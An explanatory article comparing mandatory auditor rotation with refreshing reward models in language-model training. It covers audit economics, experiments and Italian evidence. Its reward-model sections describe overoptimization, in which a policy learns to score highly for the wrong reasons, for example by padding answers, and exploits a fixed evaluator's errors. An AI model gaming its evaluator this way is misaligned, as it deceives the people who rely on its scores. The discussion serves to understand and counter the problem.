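# Mandatory auditor rotation and what it suggests about refreshing reward models

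## What audit rotation and reward models are

Mandatory audit-firm rotation requires a company to change its audit firm after a set number of years. Italy adopted such a rule in 1975, and the European Union has applied one since 2016. South Korea has tried both a term limit and designation, in which the regulator, not the company, appoints the auditor. Supporters argue that an auditor who has checked the same books for many years checks them less carefully, while opponents reply that a new auditor does not know where to look for problems.

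Developers of AI language models face a related choice about reward models, the learned systems that score a language model's outputs during training. Long training against one fixed reward model tends to produce outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers can then refresh the reward model by retraining it on new data or replacing it with a different one. Whether experience with auditors is a useful guide to this choice depends on how auditors and reward models each work and fail.

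### What an audit certifies, and who pays for it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines the evidence behind them and gives an opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates this work. Its standard *AS 1000* (2024) requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement, roughly an error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. The standards don't set a numerical level, though *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) describes a 5% risk of misstatement as a common rule of thumb.

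A company pays its own auditor. When PCAOB (2011) asked for public comment on rotation, its chairman, James Doty, spoke of "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". Investors want the auditor to challenge management, but the audit firm wants to earn next year's fee. That incentive is stronger if the firm priced its first audits below cost in the hope of profitable later years, a practice known as lowballing.

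Investors cannot easily tell whether the auditor has given in. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, describe audit assurance as essentially a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. Doxey and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which Auditor A does almost no work, Auditor B carries out a thorough audit, and both issue clean opinions. Most companies' statements contain no material misstatement, so both opinions are probably correct. The two audits look identical from outside, even though only A would have missed an error had there been one.

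### Long tenure and the two kinds of rotation

Tenure is the number of consecutive years an auditor has served the same company. Linda DeAngelo's much-cited 1981 definition equates audit quality with the market's assessment of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. Tenure's effect on quality is hard to predict because long-serving auditors know the client better, which helps with discovery, but may also become attached to the client and less willing to report what they find. In a hypothetical example, a new auditor discovers 60% of breaches and reports 95% of those, or 57% of all breaches. A long-serving auditor discovers 80% and reports 75% of those, or 60% of all breaches. Small changes in either the discovery or the reporting rate would reverse the ranking.

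Familiarity can also make auditors worse at discovering misstatements. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, distinguish the economic and social bonds that weaken an auditor's objectivity from the complacency that comes from repeating the same task every year. In its *Close-Off Document*, IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, treats understanding of the client as fundamental to audit quality, but also treats long association as a threat to objectivity and skepticism.

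Most studies have linked longer auditor tenure to better reporting, but it is hard to tell whether tenure is the cause. Companies with poor accounts quarrel with their auditors and replace them more often, so bad reporting may lead to short tenure. Singer and Zhang reduced this problem by studying only companies that later corrected their accounts. They measured tenure up to the year the misstatement began, then counted how many annual reports it affected. Misstatements were about 9.4% shorter under short tenure than under medium tenure, and about 6.4% longer under long tenure. The increase in duration came within the first ten years of tenure, and they found no significant further effect after that.

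They also used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors whatever the state of their books. Misstatements at those companies ended sooner than at matched companies that kept their auditor. This is decent evidence that a fresh look helps, but Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta point out in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that a firm taking over from a disgraced predecessor has unusual reasons to look for problems. A firm that takes over on a date fixed years in advance may not have those reasons.

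Partner rotation is a milder rule that requires a change of the accountant who leads the audit but lets the audit firm stay. The United States requires it after five years. IESBA's *Stakeholder Questionnaire* describes an international code that allows seven, after which the lead partner must now stay away for five years, up from two. A new partner brings a fresh perspective, but Cameran and colleagues expect a much smaller effect than from a change of firm, because the firm's methods and its strategy for that client will probably carry over. The firm's wish to keep the client will probably carry over too. Firm rotation ends that commercial relationship, but it also loses more of the accumulated knowledge.

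### How researchers measure audit quality indirectly

Nobody can observe the quality of a single audit, so researchers infer it from data using indirect measures. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, complain that the field has many such measures and little guidance on choosing among them. Much of the disagreement about rotation arises because studies use different measures.

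Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that is neither cash nor explained by normal business. Profit includes sales for which customers have not yet paid, and a manager who wants a better year can book doubtful sales or overvalue unsold stock. A strict auditor should object. Cameran and colleagues use a simple version based on working capital, here mostly unpaid customer bills plus stock, minus the company's own unpaid bills:

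abnormal accruals = actual working capital − (last year's working capital ÷ last year's sales) × this year's sales

For example, a company had sales of 100 million and working capital of 20 million last year. This year sales are 110 million, so the formula predicts working capital of 22 million. Actual working capital is 27 million, so abnormal accruals are 5 million, or about 4.5% of sales. A researcher would count that as a hint of lax auditing, but the gap may exist because one large customer paid in January instead of December. The formula cannot separate manipulation from an ordinary change in the business, and a high figure may reflect the company's managers more than its auditor.

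A related approach looks at how promptly a company recognizes losses. In 1997 Sudipta Basu devised a test that treats a falling share price as bad news and measures whether earnings reflect bad news faster than good news. Researchers take prompt recognition as a sign that the auditor insisted on caution. This assumes that more caution means better auditing, but a company that writes off sound assets too early also misstates its position. Like accruals, the test doesn't separate the company's reporting from the auditor's work.

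Restatements are more direct. A company that withdraws and corrects its accounts has admitted that the audited version was wrong. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) checked 14 common measures against the allegations about particular audits in 141 enforcement cases by the US securities regulator (the SEC) and 153 investor lawsuits. Restatements predicted all six of the most frequent allegations, such as failure to gather enough evidence and lack of independence. Abnormal accruals predicted none of them. But restatements are rare and depend on somebody finding the error and admitting it, so an auditor who never looks hard may go for years without one.

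How much this matters is in dispute. PCAOB inspectors examined 4,668 audits between 2009 and 2022, according to figures from the audit profession's own research body, published by NACD, the US association of corporate directors. The inspectors judged 1,451 of them deficient, about 31%, yet only 37 led to a major restatement. Doxey and colleagues regard low restatement rates as evidence that audit opinions are highly accurate across the market, even if inspectors find fault with the paperwork. That is a fair reading for the market as a whole, but restatement rates are less help in comparing auditors in their second and ninth years, because a few dozen restatements leave little to compare and because an auditor's tenure may itself affect whether an error is ever discovered.

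Regulators' sanctions are also rare. Cameran and colleagues report that the Italian stock-market regulator's suspension rate for audit partners was 1.42% from 1992 to 2004. Sanctions also depend on whom the regulator chooses to pursue. Rajgopal and colleagues note that the SEC is, if anything, less likely to pursue the largest audit firms, and that most cases settle, so no court establishes whether the audit was bad.

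A last group of studies uses share prices to infer how much investors trust a company's accounts. If they trust the accounts, an earnings surprise should move the price more. Gipper and colleagues compared three-day share returns with the gap between reported earnings and the median analyst forecast, and found that the price response grew by almost 20% after the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. However, analysts' forecasts are biased, and researchers must estimate the response from many announcements, which adds noise. The response also reflects what investors believe about the accounts, and a rotation rule may reassure them without improving the audits.

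The measures agree only loosely with expert inspection. In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, Aobdia compared 15 of them with confidential results from the PCAOB's inspections and from audit firms' internal ones. Three matched both sets of results: restatements, audit fees, and whether a company reported earnings at or just above zero. Seven matched one set and five matched neither. In an earlier working paper, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, he found that the public measures he tested together explained only 6% to 15% of the likelihood of a deficiency finding. He also found a weak link with the size of abnormal accruals. A result about rotation that rests on accruals alone therefore deserves less confidence than one that restatements or inspections also support.

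### How a reward model works

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train a reward model to imitate people's judgments. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The starting language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person or another AI model marks which is better. The reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a single number. Developers usually build it by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a score.

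The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, in which case training would push the two scores toward the opposite order. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

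The labels are themselves unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, and that the paper's own reward models correctly predicted held-out preferences about as often.

Next the developer trains the policy, the AI model that will do the actual work. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. (A cheaper alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.) During training most developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

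training reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the logarithm for a long response is 30, the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.3 points, which a modest gain in score would offset. At β = 0.2 it is 6 points, and the policy will stay close to the starting model. The penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them, and it restrains real improvement in the same way.

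### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising evaluator score still means rising true quality. At first both rise together, but then the score keeps climbing while true quality levels off and begins to fall. Excessive length is a common symptom. If annotators somewhat preferred fuller answers, the reward model may score answers higher just for being longer, and the policy learns to pad.

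This happens because the reward model learned from the starting model's responses, and as Wolf and colleagues explain, training moves the policy toward responses unlike any in that data. Calibration, the match between an evaluator's scores and true quality, is especially poor among high-scoring responses, which are the ones training makes more likely.

To observe this, experimenters need a measure of true quality, and asking people to judge every response would cost too much. They commonly use a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for true human preferences. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to label the training pairs for reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then scored the trained policies with both. With a single reward model and a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, a KL penalty alone could prevent overoptimization only at β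 = 0.2, and that setting reduced performance considerably. Audit researchers have no equivalent of the gold score. However, the gold score is itself a model's estimate, so the experiment cannot reveal any fault the gold model shares with the models under test.

Many developers also use judges, which are language models that grade outputs, usually by following a prompt and sometimes after special training. A reward model returns only a number, whereas a judge can work through written criteria and explain its assessment before giving a grade. Developers use judges to test finished models and, after converting the grades to numbers, to provide reward in training. A judge used in training is open to overoptimization, like any other fixed evaluator. It is easier to change than a reward model because a developer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, but if the underlying model stays the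 same, new instructions may not change much about how it grades.

That last difficulty applies to auditors too. Some mistakes are an evaluator's own errors, and a replacement has a fair chance of catching them. Others are shared errors, which the possible replacements make as well. Two reward models that learned from the same annotators, who preferred long answers, will both score padded answers too highly, and two audit firms with the same training may accept the same doubtful accounting. Changing the evaluator leaves shared errors in place and can lose what the old evaluator had learned about the company or the task. When does changing the evaluator help, and what are the drawbacks?

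## Economic models and laboratory experiments on limiting an auditor's term

A term limit can change how an auditor behaves long before the replacement arrives, because an auditor with a fixed end date has less future income to protect. Economists disagree about whether this makes audits better. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument in the laboratory, using either students playing for money or practicing auditors working through hypothetical cases.

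### The profit an incumbent auditor fears losing

The argument begins with DeAngelo's second 1981 paper, on lowballing, and Simunic and Stein (1986) set it out in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms bidding for the work know that the winner will have a cost advantage over outsiders in later audits. Competition therefore pushes the first fee below the first year's cost, and the winner recovers the loss through later fees that exceed cost. Economists call these later profits quasi-rents because they are a return on money the auditor has already spent.

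The client has a hold over the auditor because it can take away the auditor's future profit by hiring someone else. The early loss does not itself create this hold. Van Elten (2018) notes in *Essays on Experimental Audit Research* that a rational auditor treats start-up costs as sunk once they have occurred.

A hypothetical example, in thousands of euros and ignoring interest, shows how a fixed end date changes this. A yearly audit costs 100, and the first one costs another 40 because the auditor has to learn the business. From the second year the auditor can charge 105, since any rival would have to spend the 40 first. If the auditor expects to keep the client for 12 years after the first, it will expect to earn 60 in profit over those years. Competing firms will therefore bid the first fee down to 80, which is 60 below the first year's cost of 140. With a six-year limit, only five profitable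 years follow the first, for a total profit of 25, so no firm will bid below 115.

Now the client's managers ask the auditor to accept a doubtful asset value. Refusing raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points. Giving way carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor 80 in fines and damages, so the expected loss is 8. If there is no limit and the auditor can always expect about 12 more years, the expected loss from refusing is half of the 60 at stake, or 30. This is more than 8, so the auditor gives way every time. With the limit, the amount at stake shrinks each year.

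| Year of the six-year term | Future profit from this client | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from giving way | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 8 | Give way |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 8 | Give way |
| 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | Refuse |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 8 | Refuse |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | Refuse |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | Refuse |

This auditor stands up to the client from the third year on, but not in the first two. In the last year, the client has no financial leverage over the auditor. A shorter limit would also reduce what the auditor stands to lose in the early years, but the start-up cost of 40 would recur more often.

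DeAngelo argued that a profitable client need not corrupt its auditor, because an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose the others. If the firm in the example has ten other clients like this one, exposure puts another 600 of future profit at risk. Giving way then has an expected cost of 68 (10% of 680), against 30 for refusing, so the firm refuses even without a term limit. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms, which have more clients to lose, should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein describe this other business as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

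This argument depends on the learning curve. Without start-up costs, the incumbent has no advantage over rivals, earns no special profit later and has no reason to bid low at the start. Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. If auditors learn little about a client over time, the cases for and against rotation are both weaker, because dismissal is less of a threat and rotation destroys less knowledge.

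### Why the models disagree

Other economists treat future profit as a reason to do good work, rather than a reason to give in to the client as in the example. Cameran and colleagues summarize a multi-period model by Elitzur and Falk (1996) in which planned audit quality falls over the engagement and is lowest in the final period. Elitzur and Falk therefore concluded that mandatory rotation harms audit quality. The decline makes sense if careful work costs money now and is rewarded through later business, since less of that business remains as the end approaches. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, outlines a similar general theory, in which the prospect of continuing profit leads auditors to maintain quality without a regulator. The theory depends mainly on auditors having a diversified fee income, so that no single client matters too much.

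These views differ over what would make an auditor lose the next contract. The prospect of future profit encourages leniency if managers choose the auditor and want leniency, but it encourages care if poor work tends to come to light and drive clients away. Both conditions can hold for the same auditor. But managers know at once when the auditor objects, whereas investors may learn of a missed misstatement years later or never, so the pressure toward leniency is probably more immediate.

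DeAngelo's argument about dismissal is mainly about whether the auditor reports a problem, while planned quality also depends on how hard the auditor looks for one. An auditor in the last year of a term can report whatever turns up without fear of dismissal, but has less commercial reason to look. If the long-serving auditor in the earlier example reported 90% of the problems it found in its last year, up from 75%, but found only 67% of all problems, down from 80%, it would still report about 60% of them overall. Niccum (2021), in *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds*, describes research by Amanda Winn in which experienced auditors reduced their effort before a rotation, although only the lead partner was due to change.

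A term limit may also discourage auditors from investing in a client from the start. Suppose a testing program built for one client costs 30 and saves 4 a year. Over 12 years it saves 48 and is worth building, but over five years it saves only 20. An audit firm may also prefer to send its most experienced people to clients it can keep. Eugene Imhoff replied in 2003 that auditors could charge more to cover the cost of frequent changes, and that shareholders would gladly pay for an independent opinion. This is a good answer for start-up costs that no auditor can avoid, but a weaker one for optional investments, because an auditor who has already agreed on a higher fee can still save money by skipping work that the client and investors cannot see.

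Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997) disputed the independence argument itself. Cameran and colleagues report their analysis as finding that a rotation rule leaves the transaction costs of collusion unchanged, so it is no harder for an auditor and a client to reach a corrupt bargain and keep to it. The rule also reduces both the chance of catching an auditor who conceals a problem and the penalty that follows. DeAngelo's bond suggests one way the penalty could shrink. If the six-year limit in the example covers every client, and the firm's other ten clients are at different points in their terms, each of those ten is worth 12.5 on average instead of 60. A firm that is caught then stands to lose 125 of other business, down from 600. In the first year of a term, the profit from one client equals a fifth of what the firm could lose elsewhere, compared with a tenth without the limit. A universal limit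 therefore weakens both the temptation to conceal a problem and the deterrent against it, and the balance between them can worsen in the early years of a term even if it improves in the late ones.

Gietzmann and Sen (2002) found more narrowly that regulators should impose rotation only in thin markets, where a few clients are very important to the auditor. There the gain in independence outweighs the cost of changing auditors. An auditor with two hundred clients already has good reason not to give in to one of them, because doing so would endanger the rest of its business, but an auditor with two depends heavily on each and has little other business to lose. This is the most useful of these results for a regulator, who can observe how concentrated an audit firm's fees are.

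Tong Lu and K. Sivaramakrishnan studied the question in two papers. In *Mandatory audit firm rotation: Fresh look versus poor knowledge* (2009), they examine how rotation affects investment efficiency, meaning how well companies direct money to worthwhile projects. They assume that some auditors lean toward conservative accounts and others toward aggressive ones, and that companies may shop for the leaning they want. When companies do, they find that rotation improves efficiency for some companies and impairs it for others. Rotation breaks up a convenient match between a company and a sympathetic auditor, but it also brings in an auditor who knows the company less well.

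Their unpublished 2010 paper follows an auditor through a single term. The auditor weighs the profit from reappointment against liability for misstatements in the audited report. Early in the term, the profit is large, so the auditor accepts more aggressive accounts. As the profit runs out, liability outweighs it and the auditor becomes more conservative. The table above follows the same logic. Italy's nine-year limit later let researchers test this prediction.

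The falling quality that Elitzur and Falk predict and the growing conservatism that Lu and Sivaramakrishnan predict could both occur in the same audit, though they look like opposites. An auditor in a last term might do less testing and also insist on lower asset values, since caution is an easy way to protect against lawsuits. The accounts would then look more conservative when measured by abnormal accruals, and a researcher could mistake this for more careful auditing.

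### Experiments on reporting and negotiation

An experimenter can assign people at random to play with or without a rotation rule, which makes it possible to separate cause from effect. Field data on tenure rarely allow this. The experimenter can also see what no company file records, such as whether the auditor knew the truth and chose to hide it.

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) compared four regimes in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*: no rule, a rule requiring managers to keep their auditor for a period, a rule requiring them to change auditors, and both rules together. According to Van Elten, pairs of students in the regime without rules played 25 rounds, one as manager and the other as auditor. The manager invested in a risky asset without knowing whether its profitability was high or low. The auditor received a private signal about the asset's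 profitability and then issued a report.

The payoffs recreated DeAngelo's conflict. Auditors earned a flat fee each round. Those who reported high profitability kept their job automatically, while those who reported low profitability risked dismissal, which meant earning nothing for at least one round. Auditors also risked a fine if their report contradicted their private signal. Under the rotation rule, a pair could stay together for at most four rounds.

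Auditors issued fewer biased reports in the two regimes with rotation than in the two without it. This supports the basic argument about future profit. Van Elten finds this unsurprising, since standard theory predicts it of people who maximize their earnings. He also points out that the reports went to the manager, not to outside investors, so an honest report may show only that the auditor wanted to avoid the fine.

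A second finding complicates the case for rotation. Without a rotation rule, many managers kept the same auditor for long periods, and Dopuch and colleagues found that managers in these relationships invested more. The extra investment could be a benefit of trust. However, managers gained when the auditor confirmed high profitability, so they may have invested more because they had learned to expect a favorable report. The extra investment is good only if it went into assets worth investing in.

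Real auditors usually argue with management before they issue a report. Wang and Tuttle (2009), in *The impact of auditor rotation on auditor-client negotiation*, studied that stage. Student pairs bargained over the value of an asset through a chat window. Both knew the range of possible values and the odds, but not the true value. Clients received the value the pair agreed on, or only a fraction of the true value if time ran out. Auditors received a flat fee either way, minus a penalty if they had agreed to too high a value. After a failed negotiation, the auditor returned to a market with one more auditor than clients, and the auditor left without a client earned nothing. In the rotation condition, pairs separated after three rounds at most.

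With rotation, auditors negotiated less cooperatively, and more negotiations ended without agreement. One auditor in the experiment typed "in your dream! I'm not going to accept". When the two sides did agree, the values were closer to what the auditor preferred than they were without rotation.

Van Elten raises two serious objections. First, the threat of unemployment was weak, because almost no auditor sat out more than one round. Auditors were therefore in a strong position with or without rotation, so the experiment did not reproduce the pressure to keep a client. Second, Wang and Tuttle had no benchmark for appropriate behavior, so they could not tell whether a tough auditor was protecting the accuracy of the accounts or just avoiding a penalty. Rotation changed the market as well as the auditor's relationship with the client, since more clients were looking for a new auditor at any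 time. The result shows that these conditions together made auditors tougher, but not that the accounts became more accurate.

Practicing auditors react to the prospect of losing a client much as the students did. Van Elten reviews a 2008 experiment in which Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez gave professional auditors a list of eight accounting discrepancies, four of them material, to discuss with a computer-simulated client. Some auditors learned that the client had invited other firms to bid for next year's audit. They raised fewer of the discrepancies than auditors who had no reason to fear losing the client.

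Arel, Brody and Pany (2006) came closer to testing the last year itself. They gave public accountants a case in which a client refused to correct a material item. Some participants read that their firm would have to leave after this audit and that a successor would review their work. Those participants said they were more likely to modify the audit opinion, which means formally qualifying their approval of the accounts. But the instructions removed the auditor's future fees and added a successor's review at the same time. Van Elten adds that the wording pointed participants toward the stricter answer, and that real auditors may hesitate more over such a severe step than people filling in a questionnaire.

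An incumbent might let a problem pass because of their own earlier decisions, as well as for money. Hatfield, Jackson and Vandervelde (2011) gave experienced auditors a case in which an error that had been too small to matter the year before had since become material. Some participants had first decided for themselves what to do about the small error, while others read that a previous auditor had let it go. Those who had made the earlier decision themselves proposed smaller corrections. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. A new auditor does not inherit it, so rotation might help even where the client has no financial hold over the auditor.

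### When a skeptical mindset reverses the result

The experiments above mostly measure whether an auditor will act on what is already known. *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) examines how much checking an auditor chooses to do. The experiment also varied whether auditors judged how likely the manager's claim was to be honest or how likely it was to be dishonest. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so a perfectly consistent person would behave the same way under either question.

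Accounting Today's *Study Questions Impact of Audit Firm Rotation on Auditor Skepticism* describes the experiment. The 226 American college students played 20 rounds over about 90 minutes, without knowing that the game was about auditing. A "green" player, representing the manager, chose between moves that represented aggressive and conservative reporting. Green then told a "blue" player, representing the auditor, which move it was, and could lie. Blue chose a low-effort or high-effort audit. Half the students kept the same partner throughout, and the other half changed partners after every round.

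The payoffs gave each player a reason to predict the other's choice. Low effort was the auditor's best choice if the manager had reported conservatively and the worst if the manager had reported aggressively. Aggressive reporting was the manager's best choice against low effort and the worst against high effort. With any pair of fixed choices, one player would want to switch. Auditors chose low effort at the following rates.

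| Question in the auditor's mind | Same partner throughout | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Is the manager honest? | 64% | 53% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | 54% | 64% |

Rotation reduced low-effort auditing by 11 percentage points among auditors looking for honesty and increased it by 10 points among those looking for dishonesty. If the groups were about equal in size, the overall rate was roughly 59% with or without rotation, and an experiment that ignored mindset would have found almost no effect. These percentages come from the 2015 coverage, and Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction to the article.

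*Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, by Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, attributes these results to confidence. An auditor who knows a manager well can easily find support for whichever possibility they are examining. An auditor looking for signs of honesty finds them and relaxes, while one looking for signs of dishonesty finds those and checks harder. With an unfamiliar manager, the auditor has less to go on in either case, so what they look for has less effect. This undercuts the usual assumption that familiarity simply breeds trust. Auditing standards already call for skepticism, and if auditors follow them, the bottom row of the table applies and rotation makes matters worse. The paper suggests that encouraging skepticism may be a cheaper remedy than rotation.

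The experiment gives better evidence about mindset than about rotation. A new partner every round corresponds to a new auditor every year, which is far more disruptive than a limit of six or ten years. Only players with a permanent partner could punish a lie in a later round, so the comparison mixes the effect of familiarity with the chance to retaliate. Low effort was also the right choice against a conservative manager, and is damaging when combined with aggressive reporting. Accounting Today reports that rotation appeared to make this combination more common, which is better evidence of harm than the effort rates alone.

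Van Elten's own experiment also favored keeping the auditor. He added an investor to the game, so the auditor had someone to protect. The investor gave money to a manager, and a random multiplier determined how much it grew. The manager proposed an amount to return. The auditor, who had a signal about the multiplier, replied with a message. The manager then made a final offer, which the auditor approved or rejected. The 240 students played either with rotation or with the same partners for several rounds, and with either a strong or a weak auditor.

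Players who stayed together formed closer personal relationships, as supporters of rotation would expect. But auditors in these relationships looked harder for solutions that suited both sides and were more willing to reject the final offer. Investors did best when the auditor stayed, though this advantage disappeared when the auditor had little power over the manager. Arruñada and Paz-Ares had argued in 1997 that continuity builds trust, which helps auditors and clients resolve conflicts, and van Elten found this effect.

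Van Elten's result can be reconciled with that of Dopuch and colleagues. In the 2001 game, a favorable report secured the auditor's next fee, so the manager controlled the income from a long relationship. Van Elten set out to study personal ties separately from the usual financial argument. Familiarity may help an auditor who can refuse the manager without losing income and harm one who cannot. If so, the problem to fix is the auditor's financial dependence on the manager, and replacing the auditor is only one way to fix it.

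### The missing build-up of client knowledge

Auditors in these games had little to learn about a client. Dopuch and colleagues' auditors received their private signal whether they had just met the manager or had worked with the same one for 20 rounds. Wang and Tuttle gave both players the same information about the asset because they assumed the auditor had already finished testing. In Bowlin and colleagues' game, an auditor could learn how a partner tended to behave, but there were no accounts to understand. A real auditor may need several years to learn how a company records its sales, which subsidiaries cause trouble and which of management's explanations have proved false.

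Rotation in most of these experiments therefore brought its main benefit, weaker ties to the client, without its main drawback. The favorable results of Dopuch and colleagues and of Wang and Tuttle are thus evidence about an auditor's willingness to report a problem, but they don't show whether a newcomer would have found it. This objection applies less to the unfavorable results. Bowlin and colleagues found that rotation could reduce effort even where a change of partner destroyed no technical knowledge, and adding such knowledge to the game would probably have made rotation look worse.

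Experimenters have studied the search for errors separately from rotation. In a 2014 experiment by Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson, a manager reported the value of an asset and the auditor decided how much to pay to verify it. Higher payments raised the chance of catching a false report. Van Elten proposes combining the two designs, so that some auditors choose their spending under a term limit and others without one. To capture accumulated knowledge, the benefit of that spending would also have to carry over from round to round. For example, an auditor might pay in the first round for a better test that keeps working until the auditor and manager separate. The experimenter could then see whether a four-round limit leads auditors to stop buying the test.

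## Italy's nine-year limit since 1975

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms for long enough that researchers can follow auditors through complete terms. The two main studies both find that a company's accounts look better late in an auditor's term than early in it, but they explain this differently. Auditors may improve because they come to know the client, in which case a term limit discards that knowledge every nine years. But they may instead improve because they no longer hope to keep the client, which would mean the limit itself produces the improvement.

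### Three terms of three years

Presidential Decree 136 of 1975 required listed companies to hire a registered audit firm. An appointment lasted three years, and the company could renew it twice. After those nine years, the firm had to leave and stay away for five. The rule first applied only to the largest listed companies and reached the rest in the mid-1980s. Pettinicchio (2011) sets out the legal texts in *Auditing and Regulations*.

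A company had to keep its auditor for a full three-year term, so the auditor needed the client's approval only twice, at the end of years three and six. Most companies reappointed the same firm both times.

The rule has changed several times since. A 1998 decree kept the three terms but omitted the waiting period, which some readers took to mean that a departing firm could never return. Consob, the stock-market regulator, then set the wait at three years. In 2005, after the accounting scandal at the food company Parmalat, legislators meant to cut the limit from nine years to six. The wording changed in parliament, and most professionals read the final text as allowing two six-year terms, or twelve years in all. Legislative Decree 303 of 2006 replaced this with a single nine-year term, so auditors appointed under it do not face a renewal decision.

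Italy kept the nine-year limit when it adopted the European Union's audit reform in 2016. McKeon (2019), in *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy*, counted eleven changes of auditor among 100 large and medium-sized listed companies between 2016 and 2017. In seven of them, the outgoing auditor had served for nine years.

### Fees and hours around a change of auditor

Critics of rotation warn that the outgoing auditor may stop trying, the client may pay more, and the incoming auditor may do worse work because it lacks experience with the company. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) looked for all three harms in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, using Italian data on audit fees and auditors' hours. The hours are valuable evidence because they measure effort directly, unlike a company's accounts.

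Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort, and the quality of their work did not fall, which counts against Elitzur and Falk's prediction that quality is lowest in the final period. But fees in the final year were 7% above normal. Cameran and colleagues suggest that auditors took the chance to charge more because they had no renewal to win, though part of the increase might reflect the cost of preparing a handover.

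Incoming auditors charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, which works out to about 28% less per hour. Their later fees were abnormally high and more than made up for the discount. This pattern is close to the lowballing that DeAngelo described, and it means rotation costs clients money overall.

The extra hours are also relevant to Simunic and Stein's complaint that nobody had demonstrated a learning curve in auditing. A first audit that takes 17% more work is decent evidence of start-up costs, although some of those hours may go on one-time tasks from which the auditor learns little about the client.

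Despite the additional work, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. The fee study therefore concludes that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation. Researchers at SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, had reached a similar view in 2003. *The Audit firm rotation rule* (Cameran, Merlotti and Di Vincenzo, 2005) summarizes their findings as extra costs, more business for the largest audit firms, and weaker audits, most noticeably in the years just after a change.

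### Stricter accounts in the last three years

Mara Cameran also led the accruals study, published in 2016 with Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta. The three researchers used 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 non-financial companies listed in Milan between 1985 and 2004, all clients of the largest audit firms. They calculated abnormal accruals with the working-capital formula described earlier and compared them across the auditor's first, second and third terms. They adjusted for each company's size, cash flow, debt, growth and profit, and for lasting differences between companies.

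Abnormal accruals were lower in the third term than in the first by 1.2% of sales, or 1.2 million euros for a company with sales of 100 million. This average difference is meaningful but small compared with the sample's standard deviation of about 11% of sales. The main calculation also excluded about 8% of the observations because they had an unusually strong influence on the result.

The study repeated the comparison using Basu's test of how promptly earnings reflect bad news, and using the response of share prices to earnings. Both analyses used a smaller sample of 784 observations. The table converts the published coefficients into more familiar quantities.

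| Measure | First term | Second term | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals compared with the first term, as % of sales | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Drop in earnings for each 10-point fall in the share price relative to the market, as % of share price | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Extra share return, in percentage points, when earnings rise by 1% of the share price | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

On every measure, the third term differs significantly from the first, while the second does not. Companies reported more cautiously in those last three years, and investors reacted more strongly to what they reported. The SDA Bocconi researchers had concluded that the stock market ignored rotation. Both findings can be true if investors ignored the change of auditor itself but found the accounts more informative later in the auditor's tenure.

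### Has the auditor learned, or stopped hoping for reappointment?

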